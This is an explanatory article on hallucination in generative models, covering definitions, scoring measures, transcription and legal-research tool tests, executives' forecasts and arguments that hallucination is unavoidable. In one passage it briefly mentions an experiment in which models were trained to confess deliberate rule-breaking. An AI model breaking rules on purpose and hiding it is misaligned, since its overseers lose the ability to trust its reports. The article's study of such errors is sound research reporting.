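# Hallucination in generative models and its effect on trust in information

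## What a hallucination is and how it is counted

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported output presented as fact. Hallucinations come from generative models, which are programs trained on many examples to produce new text, images, video or sound. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one type, the language model. Typical hallucinations include wrong dates, nonexistent court cases and books, and sentences in a transcript that nobody spoke. They read as well as true output, so readers can seldom detect them from the wording alone. Researchers disagree about why hallucinations arise and whether anyone can eliminate them.

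Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, finished his doctorate in 2001. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post for general readers, his team asked a widely used chatbot for his dissertation title and his birthday, and got three different wrong titles and three wrong dates. The technical paper behind the post, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), reports the answers of three systems to the dissertation question, all without searching the web. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon in 2002. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama model gave MIT in 2007 and a title about algorithms for playing games. All three titles are wrong, though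 each would suit a machine-learning researcher of his generation.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. No step in this loop checks whether a statement is true. Where one continuation is far more probable than the rest, as with Einstein's birthday, the model produces it nearly every time. Where the probability is spread over many dates, the software still picks one, and the sentence is just as fluent. Kalai and his co-authors asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January,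 all of them wrong, since he was born in autumn.

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of writing and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. As OpenAI points out, the writing has no labels marking sentences as true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language.

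Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers give the model examples of good answers, collect ratings of its own answers from people or other models, and adjust its parameters to favour whatever earns a high reward. At this stage a model can learn to abstain, that is, to decline to answer or say "I don't know".

Retrieval happens later, when somebody asks a question. The software fetches documents, for example by web search, and gives them to the model along with the question. The model can then draw on those documents as well as on what its parameters encode. This helps with facts that the parameters lack, but it also allows a different error, in which the model misreports a document.

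### Where the word came from

The word "hallucination" first described something useful. *Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 1999) presented a program that sharpened photographs of faces. From two or three coarse images it produced one with 16 to 64 times as many pixels, filling in detail from what it had learned about faces in general. Baker and Kanade described the extra pixels as "in effect, hallucinated", and the program was designed to add them. Later computer vision researchers used the word for a fault in captioning systems, which listed objects absent from the picture. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) used it for translations "completely untethered from the source material".

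Research on automatic summaries gave the term a sharper definition. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to compare 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. A summary counted as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the article, and more than 70% of the summaries met that definition. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) defended borrowing the term from psychology on the grounds that a person's hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real, and hallucinated text likewise appears to be based on something real.

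After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the term spread to medicine, law and the press, and its meaning became less precise. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched 14 databases up to October 2023 and found 333 works that defined it, with no agreed definition among them. They also report medical researchers' objection that a model has no senses to misfire and that the metaphor stigmatises people with schizophrenia. Alternatives include "confabulation" and, among some philosophers, "bullshit", but "hallucination" remains the usual term.

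### Contradicting a source and being false about the world

Hallucinations are usually divided into intrinsic and extrinsic. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts a source that the user supplied. In an example from Ji and colleagues, an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, but the summary gives 2021. An extrinsic hallucination, in the original sense, adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The addition may be true. One of the programs that Maynez and colleagues examined correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the year was not in the article. However, they judged over 90% of the extrinsic additions to be wrong.

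Chatbots often answer without a source document, so the meaning of "extrinsic" has shifted. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses it for output that is false about the real world, which is now the usual sense for chatbots. The invented dissertation titles are extrinsic hallucinations, while a wrong figure in the summary of an uploaded contract is an intrinsic one. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) makes a similar distinction between "factuality" and "faithfulness" hallucinations.

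The same answer can count as a hallucination under one definition and as correct under another. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical user who supplies a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who tests general knowledge would call it correct.

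They propose specifying three things before counting hallucinations: a reference world (what is true for the task), a view (how much of that world the model can see) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree). An output then contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in the reference world under that policy. A claim that nobody can evaluate counts as unknown, not false. The scheme doesn't settle whether the passage or the real world should take precedence in the Holmes case, but it requires anyone who publishes a figure to choose. Liu and colleagues argue that without that choice, it is unclear what a claim like "reduces hallucinations by 40%" means.

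### Errors that look the same from outside

Many researchers distinguish hallucination from other chatbot errors, mostly because the remedies differ. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination especially narrowly, as output that is inconsistent with the user's input or the training data. For example, a model whose training text stops in September 2023, when asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, might name the Tokyo games of 2021. That answer is out of date, because Paris hosted the games in 2024, but it is consistent with the training data, and newer information would correct it. A model that is asked about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, and praises its unusual collection is hallucinating, because nothing in the question or the training data supports the answer.

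Under the same rule, a falsehood copied from the training text, such as a popular myth, does not count as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues do count copied falsehoods as model errors, which they label "garbage in, garbage out", but they also argue that a model trained on error-free text would still produce false statements.

Reasoning errors are harder to classify. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The model didn't need any outside facts, since the word was in the question, but it receives the word in chunks (roughly D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than as individual letters. A related model that works through problems step by step spells the word out and correctly counts one D. Kalai and colleagues call the miscount an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the prompt, while Yona and colleagues put reasoning errors in a separate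 category.

A hallucination also differs from a lie. Lying means stating something other than what one holds true, and a model that has no better answer available is not doing so. Yona and colleagues call a model's confident errors "honest mistakes". They would reserve the word "hallucination" for these errors, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge would not count. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to confess to deliberate rule-breaking. The training worked, but it did not carry over to hallucinations, as one would expect if a model often has no internal sign that its answer is false.

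An outdated answer, a copied myth and an invented title look the same to the person who asked the question. A test that checks answers against real-world facts also marks all three wrong.

### Pictures, video and speech

Models that work with images and video also hallucinate. Those that describe photographs mention objects that are not there, sometimes because patterns learned from text outweigh what is in the image. A video of Scotland's Glenfinnan Viaduct generated by OpenAI's Sora has a second railway track, which the real bridge lacks, and a second chimney on the steam engine.

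Speech transcription offers the cleanest test, because the correct transcript of a recording without speech is empty. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, ran 42 clips of room tone, the faint sound of an empty room, through a version of OpenAI's transcription model Whisper. The model wrote words for 61.9% of the clips and only a full stop for the rest, so the figure is 100% if a lone full stop counts as output. The part of Whisper that writes the transcript is a language model guided by the audio. When the audio provides little evidence, it falls back on likely text, such as "thank you for watching".

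Other published figures for Whisper vary widely. Koenecke and colleagues, whose 2024 study Zolkepli summarises, transcribed more than 13,000 clips from a research archive on aphasia, a language disorder. They found entirely invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the transcripts, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for instance because they added violence or false claims of authority. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test by Barański and colleagues in which Whisper produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. The two rates do not conflict, because the 1% figure comes from recordings of people talking.

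Zolkepli also measured how suppressing this fault affects the transcription of real speech. A version of Whisper that another group had tuned on Malay speech and non-speech sounds produced words for only 16.7% of the silent clips. But it recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for OpenAI's version. Any useful measure has to track the answers a system withholds, because a transcriber that never writes anything, or a chatbot that always abstains, would otherwise get a perfect score.

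### Counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used test of this sort from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The model answers short factual questions in fields such as law, health and software without web search, and is advised that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each response. If the answer is 24.8, a reply of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

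Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstentions. The main measures are then:

- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*), the share of all questions that the model gets right;
- error rate = *i* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*), the share of all questions that it gets wrong;
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*), wrong answers as a share of the questions that it did not get right;
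- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*), the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

The 2025 paper called the last of these the "Omniscience Index", and the current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, calls it the net score. It runs from −100 to 100. A model gets 0 if it abstains on everything or if it is right and wrong equally often.

Suppose we ask two models 100 questions each. Model A gets 80 right, gets 12 wrong, and abstains on 8. Model B gets 45 right, gets 2 wrong, and abstains on 53.

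| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 45% |
| Error rate, all questions | 12% | 2% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 13% | 4% |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 4% |
| Net score | 68 | 43 |

A has a much higher hallucination rate than B but also a much better net score. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right. A failed on 20 questions and gave a wrong answer to 12 of them, while B failed on 55 and gave a wrong answer to 2. The rate therefore describes how a model behaves when it can't answer correctly, and it is a poor guide to how many false answers a user will meet. If A had correctly answered the 8 questions it skipped, its hallucination rate would have risen from 60% to 100%, even though it gave the same number of false answers.

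The net score also rests on a judgement that one wrong answer cancels one right answer. That may be fair in a quiz, but it is surely too mild for drug doses. If each right answer adds one point and each wrong answer subtracts *k* points, A scores 80 − 12*k* and B scores 45 − 2*k*, so B scores higher once *k* exceeds 3.5.

### Confidence

These counts do not show whether B abstained on the right questions, which depends on how well its confidence tracks its correctness. Confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways.

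Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, measured over many answers. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and the same match holds at every other level. Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues show that a model can have perfect calibration and no discrimination. If it gives every answer a confidence of 60% and is right 60% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to pick out the wrong answers.

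A second invented model is also right on 60 questions out of 100. It gives 90% confidence to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are right. It is calibrated too, but its confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones. If it abstained whenever its confidence was low, its wrong answers would fall from 40 to 5, but it would also lose 15 right ones.

Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The constant model scores 0.5, no better than chance. The second model scores about 0.81, and a model that separated right from wrong answers perfectly would score 1.

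### What "4%" can mean

The statement that a model "hallucinates 4% of the time" is nearly meaningless without a denominator. OpenAI uses "rate of hallucination" for wrong answers as a share of all questions, while Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get right. A model with 95 right answers, 4 wrong ones and 1 abstention has a rate of 4% by OpenAI's count and 80% by Artificial Analysis's. The rate also depends on which questions are asked. A test that keeps only hard ones, as AA-Omniscience does, will produce more errors than everyday use.

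For longer texts, the hallucination rate also depends on whether one counts individual claims or whole texts. If each claim in a report has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, then a report with thirty claims has about a 45% chance of containing at least one false claim. A developer could truthfully advertise a 2% error rate even though nearly half of these reports contain a mistake.

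## The view that progress will remove hallucination

In 2023 and 2024, several technology executives forecast that hallucination would soon stop being a serious problem, and three of them gave a date. They saw it as a fault of early models that larger models, better training and access to documents would remove. None of them said which questions they meant or what total the errors would be measured against, so readers have to judge the forecasts by their wording.

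### The forecasts

In June 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he thought hallucination would be in a "much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", which means between December 2024 and June 2025. By then, he said, "we won't still talk about these". He was speaking at a university in Delhi, according to an Associated Press article (O'Brien, 2023), and was replying to Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who builds AI systems that invent recipes. Bagler had told him that a hallucinated recipe was a serious problem. Altman gave little reason for his forecast, except that a model has to balance creativity against accuracy and would need to learn which of them the user wants. He also told the audience that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anybody on Earth.

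Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and by then ran the startup Inflection AI, went further, writing on Twitter the same month that "LLM [large language model] hallucinations will be largely eliminated by 2025". He repeated the forecast on 12 October 2023, in a talk transcribed by The Economic Club of New York (2023). "Probably in the next two years", he said, "we're going to largely eliminate hallucinations entirely". This moved the deadline to October 2025, and it is unclear whether he meant "largely" or "entirely".

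In a blog post that WRAL TechWire (2023) dates to 11 July 2023, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates listed hallucination among the AI risks he considered manageable. He was optimistic that "over time, AI models can be taught to distinguish fact from fiction", but set no deadline. According to O'Brien, he cited a 2022 paper from OpenAI as promising work.

Raza Habib, the head of Humanloop, a London startup that worked on training language models, gave the shortest estimate. At a conference in London on 16 April 2024, Fortune pressed him on how long a solution would take, and he answered "Within a year". Unlike Altman, he gave a technical argument, based on how well models are calibrated before developers train them on human preferences.

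### Larger models

Suleyman gave scale as his reason. He said each generation of models used about ten times as much computation as the one before, and he expected models at least 10,000 times larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, within five years. More computation lets a model learn more of the connections between words in its training text. GPT-2, from 2019, could barely complete a sentence, while GPT-4 wrote almost as well as a person and followed instructions more closely than its predecessor. He thought it "quite predictable" that accuracy would keep rising too.

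Good evidence supported part of this view. According to OpenAI's March 2023 technical report, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on internal factual tests that OpenAI had designed to provoke errors. A larger model has more parameters for encoding facts and needs fewer repetitions to learn each one.

However, the gains were uneven. Kandpal and colleagues, in a 2022 paper on long-tail knowledge, counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The largest model in the BLOOM family answered about 25% of questions correctly when roughly ten documents mentioned both, and over 55% when ten thousand did. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer such questions well. That same year, Mallen and colleagues tested models on 14,000 questions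 about people, places and works of varying popularity, and similarly found that scale mainly helped with the popular ones. These findings count against Suleyman's argument, because people often ask chatbots about obscure subjects.

The largest models were generally the least truthful on TruthfulQA, a test that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021. It has 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of a myth or mistaken belief. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror, and people often write that it brings seven years of bad luck. A larger model is better at predicting what people write, including their mistakes. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Lin and colleagues concluded that changing the training objective would improve truthfulness more than scaling up alone.

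### Human feedback

That change of objective was already under way. In training with human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers adjust the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early assistant trained this way, reported that on tasks such as summarising a supplied text it added unsupported information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for the original GPT-3. The GPT-4 report describes a similar gain on TruthfulQA, where GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before human feedback and much better afterwards.

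The same report contains the best evidence for Habib's argument. OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions and compared the probability it assigned to each option with how often that option was right. The average gap between the two was 0.7 percentage points before training on human feedback and 7.4 points afterward. Habib took this to mean that "the knowledge is kind of there already" and that developers only had to avoid destroying it while they made the model easier to steer. If a model's confidence is reliable, software can make it abstain when confidence is low.

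This is a much better argument than extrapolation from past progress, since it identifies a signal that a developer could use. But the plots cover multiple-choice questions with four options, while a chatbot usually has to compose an answer without being given options. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee good discrimination, so a model's confidence may still not help identify which answers are wrong. Even a perfect confidence signal would only let a model withhold false answers, not replace them with true ones, so users might get far more abstentions than they would accept.

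### Longer reasoning

Some errors occur when a model must give the result of a long calculation immediately, without working through the intermediate steps. Researchers showed in 2022 that models solved many more arithmetic problems when they wrote out the steps first. On 31 May 2023, about a week before Altman spoke in Delhi, OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step* and presented its method as a way to reduce hallucinations. OpenAI's researchers trained one grading model to judge every step of a mathematical solution and another to judge only the final answer. They had each grader choose the best of many candidate solutions. The step-by-step grader chose a correct solution for 78% of the problems, and the other grader did so for 72%.

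Longer reasoning helps when the answer follows from information the model already has. A model can count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" by spelling the word out, but it can't work out Adam Kalai's birthday, however long it reasons. At best, it will detect that it lacks the answer. When a fact isn't in its parameters, the model needs a document that contains it.

### How retrieval works

Companies that sold AI tools to lawyers put most of their faith in retrieval, and made the boldest claims for it. LexisNexis, one of the two companies that dominate legal research in the United States, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at the other, Thomson Reuters, claimed that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, collected these claims and tested them. They describe a typical system, which works roughly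 like this:

1. The software turns the user's question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts on similar subjects get similar numbers.
2. It compares these numbers with those of the documents in a database and fetches the closest matches. Some systems search by keyword as well.
3. It filters the matches and extracts the passages that look most useful.
4. It gives those passages to the language model along with the question.
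5. The model writes an answer, usually with citations.

Suppose someone asks what year the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*. Without retrieval, the model relies on its parameters. This works for such a famous case, but for an obscure one the model may produce a plausible but wrong year. With retrieval, the software looks up the case and the model can copy the date. Mallen and colleagues found in 2022 that retrieval helped most with little-known subjects, where making models larger helped least, which was a good reason to combine the two.

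A model that uses retrieval still generates its answer by next-token prediction. The retrieved passages make a correct answer much more probable, but they do not guarantee that the answer will match them.

### Where retrieval fails

The search may fetch the wrong document. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis's research chatbot, about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases. The chatbot relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding term with a different meaning. They also asked it for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by another judge, probably because the plaintiff was called Luther and the text used the word "judge" nine times.

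In law, a document can be on the right subject and still be useless, because a later court has overruled it or it applies in another state. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The case it cited was real and still valid, but described the older ruling. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a cited authority must exist and also support the claim in that jurisdiction, on that date and at that stage of the case. Similarity of wording is a poor guide to whether an authority meets these conditions.

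The model may also misread a relevant document that the search found. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a Thomson Reuters product, gave the researchers an answer stating that a court had recognised players' full ownership of what they created in the online game Second Life. The court had only described an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game. Another answer stated the opposite of a Supreme Court ruling.

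Finally, the citation may not support the claim beside it. Lexis+ AI presented a rule on vehicle searches as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. A lawyer who clicked the link would find a real case and would have to read it to discover the mistake. Such errors are also common in court documents. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support.

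A good system would indicate when the search had missed the right document. Demir tested this with 5,314 passages from US court opinions. Each passage cited a case, and the model had to choose that case's ruling from a list or answer "none of these". In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the correct ruling on the list with a similar one from another case. Six language models, most of them cheap and all using little or no reasoning, still chose a ruling in 38% to 86% of those items. The most cautious system, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, chose a ruling in 30% of them. But it also answered "none of these" in 26% of the items where the correct ruling was on the list.

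### The Stanford test of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, wrote 202 legal questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, before running the test, so that nobody could suspect them of picking questions the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 were about law that varies by place or time, such as points on which courts disagree. Thirty asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise.

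The researchers entered the questions by hand into three commercial tools between March and May 2024, and graded the answers themselves. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without citations. Another grader re-marked 48 answers without seeing the first three graders' marks, and agreed with those marks on 85% of the answers.

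| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column mainly because it completed so few answers. About 46% of its completed answers contained a hallucination, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words, which left more room for errors.

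The causes also differed. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, so better search might have prevented many of them. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often after the search had found relevant documents, so better search alone would have prevented fewer of them.

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 working without documents. That comparison probably makes them look slightly better than they were, since the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. The questions were also deliberately hard, so the figures are not an estimate of how often lawyers met errors in daily work, but they are enough to refute the claim that retrieval had reduced hallucinations to nearly zero.

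### Newer tests of legal tools

The Stanford figures are out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that LexisNexis has since released Protégé (January 2025) and Thomson Reuters has released its latest CoCounsel (August 2025).

The most detailed later test, *VLAIR* (2025) by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, covers neither. It put 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT and three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had written them. The specialist tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT, which could search the web, scored 80%. For citing valid sources, the specialist tools scored six points higher on average. Scores were 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, where one would expect retrieval to work less well.

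This cannot be read as a rise from the 65% that Lexis+ AI scored in 2024, because the products, questions and marking schemes all differ. The sample is also self-selected, because Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing, and according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private.

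There is little public evidence on the newest products. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel in April 2026, which shows that errors still occur but not how often. Alexander's *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (2026) describes Thomson Reuters' own test, in which experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel's work on 50 complex tasks. The company chose the tasks and employs Alexander. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of research on legal AI, found that independent studies appear slowly and that each covers particular tools at one point in time.

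Another hope is that AI could catch these mistakes before they reach a court. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted citation errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, as an agent that could look things up, found 84% of the errors, but its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was 55%, which implies that more than half of its warnings were mistaken. It did worst on the subtle errors.

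### A lower rate and a solved problem

The optimists' best argument is that these remedies add up. Scale helps with common facts, human feedback with myths, longer reasoning with logic, and retrieval with rare or recent facts. A calibrated model could abstain on whatever is left. Optimists could also point out that models had gone from incoherence to near-human writing in about four years, and that many faults critics had called permanent disappeared with the next release.

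By the end of 2023, that evidence strongly supported the forecast that error rates would fall, but not the forecast that hallucination would disappear. No published result showed a general-purpose model close to zero errors on open questions, and the work on rare facts suggested that progress would be slowest on the questions where models were weakest. The linguist Emily Bender said the problem "isn't fixable." Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, told O'Brien in 2023 that a system designed to predict the next word would get it wrong at some rate.

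Hallucination can become much rarer and still be a practical problem. Suppose that 8% of a model's claims are false and that the figure halves every year. After three years it would be 1%, but a report with thirty independent claims would have a 26% chance of containing at least one false one. To bring that chance below 1%, the share of false claims would have to fall to about 1 in 3,000, which would take eight years from the start at the same pace.

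A lower rate of hallucination would be enough to fulfill Altman's prediction of a "much, much better place", but not his prediction that people would stop talking about hallucination. Suleyman and Habib forecast something close to a solution. Gates set no deadline or threshold for his hope, so hardly any result could refute it. A later section compares the dated forecasts with what happened.

### Tolerating errors

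Some optimists thought a solution was unnecessary. "I don't think it has to be solved to make it useful", Habib told Fortune. People already use imperfect tools. Google returns a ranked list of links for users to choose from, and Perplexity, an AI search engine, attaches citations to its answers. On this view, a company should design its product so that users can catch mistakes.

This works well when claims are easy to check. It works less well in legal research, where Magesh and colleagues found that a lawyer would have to verify every proposition and citation, which uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, which made a claim that was likely to be false harder to check. This may have happened because the software removed citations to overruled cases after the model had written the text.

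Others went further and welcomed some invention. Habib wanted future models to be "conjecture machines" that propose strange new ideas, which would then be filtered in some way. Shane Orlick, the president of Jasper AI, which sells writing software to marketing firms, called hallucinations "an added bonus" because they gave customers angles they would never have thought of. This is a fair defence of invention, but much of it does not concern hallucination in the sense used here. A slogan or a hypothesis is harmless as long as nobody presents it as fact. The problem arises when the same system writes a slogan and a dosage in the same confident tone. Altman conceded as much when he said that a model must learn whether the user wants invention or fact.

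By 2025 a more modest standard had appeared. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May of that year that models probably hallucinate less than people do (Gülen, 2025, *AI might be hallucinating less than humans do*). The Vals AI test gives this some support in law. Lawyers who answered the same questions without generative AI scored 69% overall, and the four AI products scored between 74% and 78%. But the lawyers wrote shorter answers and lost marks for what they left out, so the scores don't show which group made more false statements.

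## The view that language models cannot avoid making things up

Some researchers think that language models will always hallucinate, however much they improve. The linguist Emily Bender and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus base this view on what a language model is and how it works. Several groups of computer scientists have instead proved theorems about what any model can learn from data. The theorems don't depend on Bender's or Marcus's account of language models, so a reader can accept one argument and reject the other.

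### Bender's argument

Bender, who directs a computational linguistics laboratory at the University of Washington, gave her reasons to O'Brien in 2023. Her argument has roughly these steps:

1. A language model is a system for "modeling the likelihood of different strings of word forms", given its training text.
2. To write, it repeatedly selects a plausible next word. It does this in the same way whether the resulting sentence is true or false.
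3. It therefore makes up everything it writes, and when people judge a sentence correct, it is correct "by chance".
4. People want to use chatbots for tasks that need true answers. The mismatch between the technology and these uses is inherent, so nobody can fix it.

She said that developers might tune models to be right more often, but that the remaining failures would probably concern obscure topics, where readers would find them harder to notice.

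Steps 1 and 2 are a fair description of pretraining and text generation, though they leave out post-training, which can reward correct answers. Step 3 is weaker, because "by chance" can mean two things. In the statistical sense, it means right no more often than a random guess. Step 3 is false in that sense, since a random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries, while models nearly always give Einstein's birthday correctly.

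Bender more likely meant that truth plays no part in the process, so a true sentence is a lucky by-product. One way to test this is to ask whether the model's answer would have been different if the facts had been different. If Einstein had been born a day later, encyclopedias would have printed that date, and a model trained on them would give it, so its answer depends on the fact through the people who recorded it. DeepSeek-V3's three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday had no such link to the facts, and any correct one would have been right by chance. Bender's description therefore fits guesses about poorly documented facts, but not answers about well-documented ones.

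The goal of predicting text also doesn't determine how a model makes its predictions. Communications of the ACM's *language models wrestle with gaps in understanding* quotes the philosopher Ben Levinstein, who thinks that language models form partial representations of the world. He calls these "abstracted hypotheses about how some components of the world work", and they help determine a model's output. They seem to improve accuracy but don't prevent egregious mistakes.

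Writing one word at a time does not prove that a language model lacks knowledge. Kalai and his co-authors at OpenAI point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time. One can rewrite any set of probabilities for whole documents as probabilities for each next word, so one can infer little from the word-by-word format about what determined the words.

Step 4 depends on how accurate a task requires a system to be. If the system must never be wrong, no language model or person is suitable. If a low error rate is enough, only measurement can show whether models are good enough. Bender's prediction about obscure errors has better support, because it agrees with the evidence that models do worst on rarely mentioned facts and doesn't depend on the claim that correct answers are lucky.

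### Marcus's version

Marcus's favourite example of hallucination is chatbot output stating that he owned a pet chicken named Henrietta. He has no chicken, and no pet of that name. He recalls in *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* that a reader sent him the output in 2023.

Marcus has long argued that a language model has no explicit record of facts to check its sentences against. It has learned which words tend to go together, and it can use these associations to invent, for example, a plausible pet with a plausible name. He does not expect larger models to fix this. Looking back on 2025, he wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 "didn't solve hallucinations". He favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with older methods such as explicit rules and databases.

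This claim is narrower than Bender's, because it allows that a different kind of AI system could solve the problem. Its best point is that a language model still has a probability for every possible next word when information is missing, whereas a database with no entry for Marcus's pets returns nothing. The claim that models contain no facts is less convincing, since a model can encode Einstein's birthday in its parameters without storing it as a separate record. A chatbot that consults a database is already a step towards the hybrid that Marcus wants, and the Stanford test of legal tools showed that such a step can reduce hallucinations without ending them.

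### Why a calibrated model must make errors

The best-known mathematical result comes from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which proves that a model that predicts text well will produce falsehoods even under ideal conditions. In the proof, the training text contains no errors, the world never changes, each document states at most one fact, and the model writes freely, without a question that might mislead it.

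The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. One example in the paper is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. By contrast, a model can learn the rule that makes 572 smaller than 120,523, so there is no statistical reason for it to get such comparisons wrong.

A model is calibrated, in the sense used here, if all the statements it generates with about the same probability are, on average, as common in real text as in its output. This is different from whether the confidence it reports is accurate. Pretraining tends to make models calibrated in this sense because, when a model gives too little probability to a whole group of statements, raising their probabilities together improves its predictions.

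Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. Remove one of the 1,000 statements at random and look for the same fact among the other 999. There is a 20% chance that it isn't there. The next birthday statement from the same source therefore also has about a 20% chance of being new. This way of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing.
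2. A calibrated model has to match the source, so about 20% of the birthday statements it generates will be ones that the training text does not contain.
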